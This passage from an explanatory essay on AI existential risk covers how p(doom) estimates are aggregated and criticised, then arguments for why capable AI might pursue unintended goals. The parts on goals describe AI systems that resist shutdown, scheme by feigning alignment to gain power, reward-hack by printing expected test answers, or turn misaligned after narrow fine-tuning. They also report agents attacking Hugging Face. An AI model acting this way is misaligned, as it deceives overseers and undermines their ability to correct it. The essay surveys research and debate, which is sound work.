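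The 1.6% headline is the geometric mean of the odds, and it drew criticism because it is neither the mean nor the median. The calculation converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. This can be a good way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. But if the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, catastrophe would happen about a quarter of the time, so a fair bet would use the ordinary mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3%. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts the simulations should put the risk at their mean, 9.6%, even though most of the simulated worlds are much safer.

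Other critics objected to mixing different people's answers. A person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others, perhaps because she has a different picture of what AI will be like. If an optimist gives all six steps 10% and a pessimist gives them all 99%, their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from one of the two people, the average total falls to 2.6%, and most of the combinations describe a view that neither of them holds.

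When Bates kept each respondent's answers together in the real survey, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the headline figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. The independence assumption had cut the estimated average risk by nearly half. The main lesson still holds, since a moderate average can come from many low-risk possibilities and a few very dangerous ones.

The simulations also kept the structure of the argument fixed, so they covered uncertainty about its numbers but not the possibility that the structure was wrong. Bates acknowledges that they allowed for only one AGI, although containing one dangerous system wouldn't guarantee that people could contain the next. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) promotes tools that describe uncertainty about AI risk without asking experts for a probability.

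### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord reasoned less formally in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. He started from the view, common among AI researchers, that AI had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then judged that it shouldn't be shocking if such systems took control of the future, especially given how hard it looked to align them. Together, his two figures imply a risk of about one in five if AI reaches that level.

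Ord's estimate is therefore closer to an overall judgement than to a calculation. It avoids the bias of multiplying many cautious numbers, but readers can't tell how much of the one in five depends on alignment being hard and how much on people failing to respond. He also described his final estimate of about 10% as a rough guide that could easily be three times higher or lower. That range, from about 3% to 30%, includes both Carlsmith's original 5% and his later figure of over 10%.

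The two approaches are also more similar than they look. Carlsmith adjusted the probabilities he gave his premises to allow for general doubts about predictions of this kind, and made sure that his longer and shorter arguments gave about the same answer. His overall judgement and the individual probabilities therefore influenced each other.

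## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Nobody can check whether a probability of doom is accurate. Surveys and tournaments record what people believe about AI catastrophe, and step-by-step arguments give some of their reasons, but none of these methods tests the estimates against events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these figures. Their critics reply that governments must act on some view of the risk, and that a number is easier to examine than a vague phrase.

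### No cases to count and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a number carries no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think a government needs especially good reasons, since its policies limit what people may do. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would have to explain to everyone harmed by the ban where the probability came from.

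One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

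A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory that has passed tests, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to estimate how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on future technology and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

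Forecasters are left to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are generally too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can show commitment among people who work on AI safety. A few elections would expose a similar bias in election forecasts, but there is no comparable record of outcomes to check these estimates against.

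Another of their arguments for an upward bias is weaker. Common scoring rules heavily penalize a forecaster for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so they say that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But as they concede in a footnote, the best answer under these rules is the mean of the range. That is also the right figure for a fair bet, so the rules don't distort her estimate.

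Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) had become a subject of public debate. In a new preface, they object that policymakers may treat a p(doom) like the other forecasts they receive, almost all of which come from a validated model or method. They add that they generally favour numerical forecasts (Narayanan advises LEAP) and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

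Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, similarly complains that charts, numbers and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He cites a precedent from the 1970s, when computer models lent support to earlier warnings that population growth would exhaust the world's food. In one of those warnings, *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that this would happen within the decade. Events could refute that prediction much more easily than they could refute an estimated 10% chance of extinction.

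### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance of each event were only 0.1%, the chance that none happens would be 74%. A record with no occurrences is therefore some evidence that 1% was too high, but about one in twenty perfectly accurate forecasters would have the same record. If exactly one event happens, the record barely helps distinguish the two figures, since the chance of that result is 15% if the true figure is 1% and 22% if it is 0.1%. She would need about ten times as many events to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

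Real records are much shorter. If each of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament had concerned an event with a 1% chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how hard it is to detect overestimates of rare events from forecasters' scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Suppose the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under two standard scoring rules, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts and about a trillion forecasts, respectively, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

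Those enormous figures depend on a setup in which the two forecasters judge different events and disagree about only the 1% of events that are very unlikely. If both judged the same events, all with a true probability below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that somewhat more than a thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. Measuring skill at forecasting rare events is therefore possible in principle, but a thousand is about six times as many questions as the whole 2022 tournament asked, and very few of those questions concerned events this unlikely.

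Forecasts of extinction can be scored only once, and only if humanity survives, which would be very weak evidence about which forecasts were accurate. Someone in 2026 might consider a 10% forecast and a 0.1% forecast of extinction by 2100 equally credible. If humanity is still here in 2100, her confidence in the lower forecast should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

### The case for giving a number anyway

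Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the original essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has an estimate of the risk, whether or not they state it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They also want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", but they don't say how small a risk that is.

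Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, also rejects the numbers. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". Yet she thinks superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group of forecasters, which is itself an estimate that the risk is fairly low.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule about who has to make the argument, but it doesn't reduce the risk. One reader of their essay points out that if nobody knows how large the risk is, it could be high as well as low. A good policy should therefore work in either case.

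Stating estimates as numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. The inconsistency would have been harder to notice if this person had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and the attack "worrying".

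Hickman also defends forecasts of events with no obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, writers published confident predictions that Russia would not invade. The example shows how a group's forecast can follow the evidence, but one success, especially one chosen afterwards, can't prove that the method works. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares tracking forecasts in this way to the regular surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s.

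The best answer to the scoring problem is to ask about things that will happen sooner and more often. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters. Its forecasters are AI systems. They estimate the chance of losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller losses could happen often enough for people to score the forecasts.

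Researchers can also look for early events that bear on extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, but warn about how the questions define them. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question is only about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

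Intermediate questions can identify people who understand AI progress, but they are only a partial guide to extinction risk, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament hardly correlated with forecasts of long-run risk. Extrapolating from small disasters to the largest one is unreliable even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal illustrates this with terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the numbers of deaths follow a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and extinction is another factor of ten million beyond them. The answer could be a thousand times lower if the trend curved down very slightly,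 or far higher if a new weapon appeared.

### How people and language models arrive at an answer

Some estimates may come from a habit of avoiding extreme answers. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to guess the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Also, if a well-known thinker says 5%, others may settle near that figure, and it starts to look like a consensus.

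Language models are an extreme case of this second problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the main ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment, five times at each available reasoning setting.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers (ESPAI 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
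| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The agreement among the 241 models is remarkable, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be. Many of the models are versions of one another, and they were trained on much the same text, which probably included published survey results and the well-known estimates by Hinton and others. In total, 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the training companies use to align their models. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project could have the same weakness.

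Two results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed a model's best guess but raised the upper end of its plausible range. Neither result shows that capable models' estimates are better informed, since these models may just have learned more of what worried people have written.

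The comparison with researchers has another flaw. The models received the ESPAI question word for word, but the prompt then described four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. The researchers' question had no such list. Kauk also used only one English prompt and one platform, so it isn't clear how much the 10% depends on the wording.

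*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study at Harvard University, shows how quickly people's answers can change. It covers the audience mentioned earlier, whose mean estimate was already 50.5% when they arrived. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

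The mean estimate of the 89 respondents rose to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change because respondents could choose from only seven ranges. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

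The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and he was also one of the study's two authors. There was no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and some people may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected. The study still suggests that newcomers' estimates are unstable, since most of them moved by at least one range after an hour of discussion and a persuasive sceptic might well have moved them the other way.

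### What a decision needs

Someone deciding on a policy doesn't always need an accurate p(doom). If she judges policies by their average results, a policy is worthwhile when

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe > cost of the policy

Suppose a policy would halve the risk of human extinction but cause 8 million deaths by delaying new medicines. If the risk is 1%, halving it saves 0.5% of eight billion lives on average, or 40 million. If the risk is 10%, it saves 400 million. People who hold either estimate should support the policy. If the delay would cause 160 million deaths instead, only those who put the risk at 10% should. The two estimates will often lead to the same decision about measures that do little harm, such as testing models before release, and may lead to opposite decisions about a long halt to AI development.

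A reader commenting on Hanania's article claims that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because in either case the aim should be to make extinction hundreds or thousands of times less likely. The aim is the same, but a 17% risk justifies giving up more to achieve it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a much lower bar for acting, calling for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. That 1% is the chance of developing the technology, so the chance of extinction could be far smaller.

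P(doom) alone can't settle a policy question, because the answer also depends on what the policy would do to the risk. Someone at 90% has no reason to support a law they think would change nothing. Someone at 2% may have a very good reason to support the same law if they think it would remove most of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would make matters worse, and if they are right, a higher p(doom) would be no argument for those restrictions.

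Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters for a decision. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form that computing would take. The forecast could have been perfect and still useless to a company about to face laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was exactly 5% would still need to know what would cause the catastrophe and which warning signs to look for.

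Gowers gives the simplest version of the argument from large numbers. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, so the work would surely be worth doing. He accepts this even though he doesn't know how worried he should be.

Some readers object to this kind of reasoning because it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern when people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. That reasoning could justify devoting everything a society has to preventing any such threat, however unlikely. The objection is much weaker against someone who counts only people alive today and thinks the risk is 10%, since people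 routinely insure themselves against much smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, but they reject the 1% estimate.

The 0.1-point reduction is even less certain than p(doom). Nobody can measure whether a research institute lowers the risk by 0.1 points, by a millionth of that, or not at all, and the eight million figure changes in proportion. Readers may also disagree about what an average means for something that can happen only once. Seat belts make a tiny difference on any one journey, but over billions of journeys they almost certainly save many lives. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of extinction has a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1% chance of saving everyone. Gowers's calculation will convince people who think only the average matters, but those who also want a reasonable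 chance of achieving something may prefer to put their effort elsewhere.

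## Why would a capable AI pursue goals its makers did not choose?

Many of the highest estimates of AI catastrophe come from people who think it will happen unless someone takes special measures to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review* (2026), is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* makes a weaker claim, that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

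Both versions have to explain why an AI would work against the people who built it. The usual explanation combines three claims: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and training gives developers only loose control over which goal it ends up with. If all three are true, a superintelligence could easily end up competing with humanity for control even though nobody wanted it to. Whether people would notice and correct the problem in time is a separate question.

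### Intelligence does not determine goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A chess program that gets better at chess still aims to win. In Bostrom's view, a superintelligence could likewise devote itself to calculating the digits of pi.

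An intelligent system might understand why people think calculating digits forever is pointless and still do it, just as a con artist can understand why his victims would object and carry on anyway. This is a reply to the common objection that a truly intelligent system would reflect on such a goal and see that it is pointless. Some philosophers believe that grasping a moral truth always motivates a person to some degree. If they are right, the thesis may fail for a system that understands morality well enough, but it would be risky to depend on that.

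The thesis is only that intelligent systems with bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. It is also compatible with optimism, because a system with good goals could keep them as it became more intelligent.

### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them eventually need to stop for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of their book's online supplement, to explain why an AI's behaviour might be partly predictable even if its final goal is not. Stopping for fuel is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued for the sake of another goal.

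The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that a few instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, and more computers, energy and money usually help.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a system that turns the whole planet, people included, into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. The system does this without any hostility toward people. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think the danger comes from indifference.

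Two goals can also conflict without being opposites. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people will compete for it.

The strength of this incentive depends on the goal. An AI that only has to add two numbers gains nothing from a second data centre. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, where extra resources always help a little more, and for systems so capable that taking resources is easier than trading for them.

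### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of instrumental convergence for a simple mathematical model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

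Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to shutdown, where it stays forever. Right leads to a fork, where it can choose to stay forever in state A or state B. The agent's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so it should go to whichever of the three end states has the highest reward.

Any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 10, can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four. Going right is therefore best for two-thirds of these goals, although none of them rewards survival itself. If there were 99 end states on the right instead of two, shutdown would be best for only 1% of the possible assignments.

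The general proof uses a similar swap. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with A's produces a goal for which going right is best. So at least as many goals favour keeping options open as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes reachable and dying leaves only one. Most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, though most look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

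They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in, and the fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The fork has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

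The theorem shows which goals would make seeking power optimal, but very little about which goals AI systems will have. It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. In the example, a developer who gives shutdown the largest reward gets an agent that always goes left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

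The proof also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Systems trained for complicated tasks are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they haven't proved it. They also don't show when an agent that keeps its own options open would take power away from others, which is the step that matters most for a catastrophe.

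Even in the model, an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the state with less power is optimal with probability 2/3, twice as often as the other. This can happen because power measures how much reward the agent could earn on average, while the probability reflects only how often each move is best.

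### Training rewards behaviour

Developers train a language model with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers in a network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They don't write goals into the model's code. The score depends only on the model's outputs, so two models with different goals and identical outputs get the same score.

A coding assistant that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to aim at writing good programs, passing tests, or satisfying whoever does the checking. These aims lead to the same behaviour as long as writing a good program is the easiest way to pass. They can lead to different behaviour when the assistant finds a shortcut, such as a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Taking such a shortcut is called reward hacking, and it serves the aim of passing tests but not the aim of writing good programs.

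*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that training on behaviour leaves so much about a system's goals undetermined that the system will pursue unintended ones by default. The problem is likely to be worse, it argues, for AI that does original science, because such a system has to learn new facts and skills as it works and so will keep meeting situations that its training didn't cover.

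The score only approximates what developers want, because a goal like "be helpful" is hard to express mathematically. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) combines this gap with the one between the score and what the system learns to pursue. The combined error may be small in everyday use, but it can cause serious failures when a system optimises very hard, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The paper concludes that nobody can reliably give an AI the intended goal, however carefully they specify it. At most, this rules out perfect alignment, and an imperfect version might still be good enough.

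Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) uses it to explain how training could produce strange inner drives. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and it gave them a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have found it very hard to predict sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training, and they think it would satisfy those preferences in ways that leave no room for people.

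But an AI's behavior in training is also consistent with its having the goals its developers intended. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, compares several hypotheses about what a future system would want. It might adopt the goals in its developers' written instructions, pursue reward itself, or pursue something that usually went along with reward in training. Each hypothesis has problems. For example, it isn't obvious that an AI would pursue reward itself, since few people pursue pleasure directly and ignore everything else, with drug addicts perhaps the closest case. The forecast also notes that pursuing the intended goals would have been a decent way to get reward. Anyone who concludes that misalignment is the default has to show that the intended goals are less likely than all the alternatives combined.

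### Can anyone count the possible goals?

One argument relies on counting possible goals, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives its general form. A superintelligence could end up with any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is a good reason to think training selects strongly for that fraction, we should expect the superintelligence's goals to fall outside it.

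Carlsmith applies a version of this argument to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to behave well during training, because good behaviour would keep the developers from changing that goal. An honest system needs a much more specific goal to earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks that there being "more" possible schemers than honest systems is a reason to take scheming seriously.

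Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and in one experiment researchers trained a network to add using only 992 of these pairs. Almost every possible way of filling in the remaining answers is wrong, so by a simple count the network should fail on new problems, but it learned a rule that worked on them too.

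Networks can learn bad rules, though. In another experiment, researchers trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad ones were close by, so training doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less.

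Carlsmith answered with an example. Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we can reasonably guess that he had Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer about his leisure time, but we still have no particular reason to think he avoids Chinese food. Similarly, Carlsmith says, networks' ability to learn addition shows that training favors some outcomes over others, but not that it favors honest systems over schemers. He would give up the counting argument given good evidence that it does.

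Others, including Hubinger, defend a corrected count that uses the possible settings of a network's numbers instead of the rules they produce. Many more settings usually produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn addition. But the simplest goal that fits the training record might not be the one developers want. One participant in the discussion adds that a sufficiently clever schemer would behave well in training to serve any goal at all, even making everything black, so good behaviour wouldn't rule out any of these goals.

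A sceptical reader replied that the number of possibilities doesn't matter once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its true chance of landing heads is close to 60%. Turner, who was first author on the power-seeking theorem, also rejects the counting arguments, and writes on his site, TurnTrout, that the alignment field is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

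Belrose and Pope are right that we can infer little from the number of bad goals alone. But their 0.1% estimate for scheming needs positive evidence that training favours honest systems, and the evidence they offer is weak. For example, they say that networks tend to learn rules under which small changes in input produce small changes in output, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it spots a chance to escape. This could matter a great deal, but nobody has been able to test it in a system capable of this kind of scheming. Their estimate also leaves out AIs that have unintended goals but hide nothing.

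An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how an AI can learn a goal its makers did not choose. They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they placed the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the problem went away.

This result supports the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, but weakens the claim that developers can do little about it. The fix took little effort because the researchers knew which two goals they needed to tell apart and could easily create levels that distinguished them. To tell a loyal AI from one waiting for a chance to take over, researchers would need to give it a chance that it believed was real, and they can't safely use a real one.

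### Human concepts and small errors

Natural selection could not give people the direct goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that AI systems, by contrast, learn from human writing, so they will plausibly understand helpfulness and honesty early in training. He accepts that a system can understand these ideas without caring about them, but thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

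Pope summarises a related argument in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Human writing contains far more examples of people with several complicated goals than of people who single-mindedly pursue one. An AI that learns from it should therefore acquire a human-like mixture of values more easily than an obsession with one goal.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their main claim with the evolution analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the analogy, which relies on one past case with a selection process very different from AI training, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers can test parts of the argument on current models.

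Even if AI systems learn something close to human values, it may not be close enough. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin everything. An AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they list values from memory, but networks that learn from examples make different mistakes. Image generators, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing one might. She adds that people's values already differ, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than leaving it to another person.

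The comparison with faces is reassuring about typical outputs, but a superintelligence might search for extreme ones. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many operation plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope use this example to show that strong optimisation needn't produce hacking or blackmail, but it also shows that a network can rate ordinary plans accurately and still be badly wrong about the plan it rates highest. So a small average error in an AI's values is reassuring only if the AI doesn't search too hard for the future that scores best.

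### Narrow training can have broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a small set of selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Because the researchers picked the questions, the 20% doesn't show how often the model would give misaligned answers in everyday use.

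In the study's most informative comparison, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, but training on these examples produced almost no misalignment elsewhere. So the model in the main experiment seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly give a user dangerous code, and to have carried that character into other tasks.

These results strengthen the claim that developers can't fully predict what a system will learn from its training. They also count against the idea that its motives will be completely alien, because the model's behaviour resembled that of a human villain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found patterns of activity inside such models that correspond to a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored alignment. None of this is evidence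 for instrumental convergence, because the model gave disturbing answers but didn't settle on a goal and pursue power to achieve it.

Reward hacking matters here because developers can encourage it by accident. A faulty test can reward a coding model thousands of times for cheating. If the model learns that it is the sort of assistant that cheats, its bad behavior could spread beyond programming, as it did with the insecure code. The damage could be much smaller if the model learns only that one test is easy to cheat on.

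### Would an AI have long-term goals at all?

All of these arguments assume that advanced AI will pursue goals fairly consistently. Gowers says his main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants to want to kill everyone. He now counts his old arguments among those that people who know the subject answered long ago. The case for catastrophe doesn't depend on an AI having feelings or desires like a person's, since a chess program can reliably defeat its opponent without them.

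Grace argues that a system can tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but it doesn't try to get a better heater. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of "if this happens, do that" rules. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thinks businesses may prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

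Belrose and Pope similarly think that an AI's "goal" is just a convenient description of its behaviour, and that nothing inside the AI has to correspond to it. Carlsmith replies that we sometimes explain a person's behaviour by a goal she really represents, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to be there and knows the flight will take her. If AI systems come to plan in this way, it won't matter much whether a philosopher would call their goals real.

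Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slight change to the argument avoids them. On this point, at least, a slight change does help, because the argument then requires only a system persistent enough to treat human interference as an obstacle and capable enough to remove it, even if that system isn't a perfect maximiser.

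Demand for AI has also changed since Grace wrote her article in August 2022. She described a possible future where most customers wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Businesses now seem much less likely to avoid building goal-directed AI.

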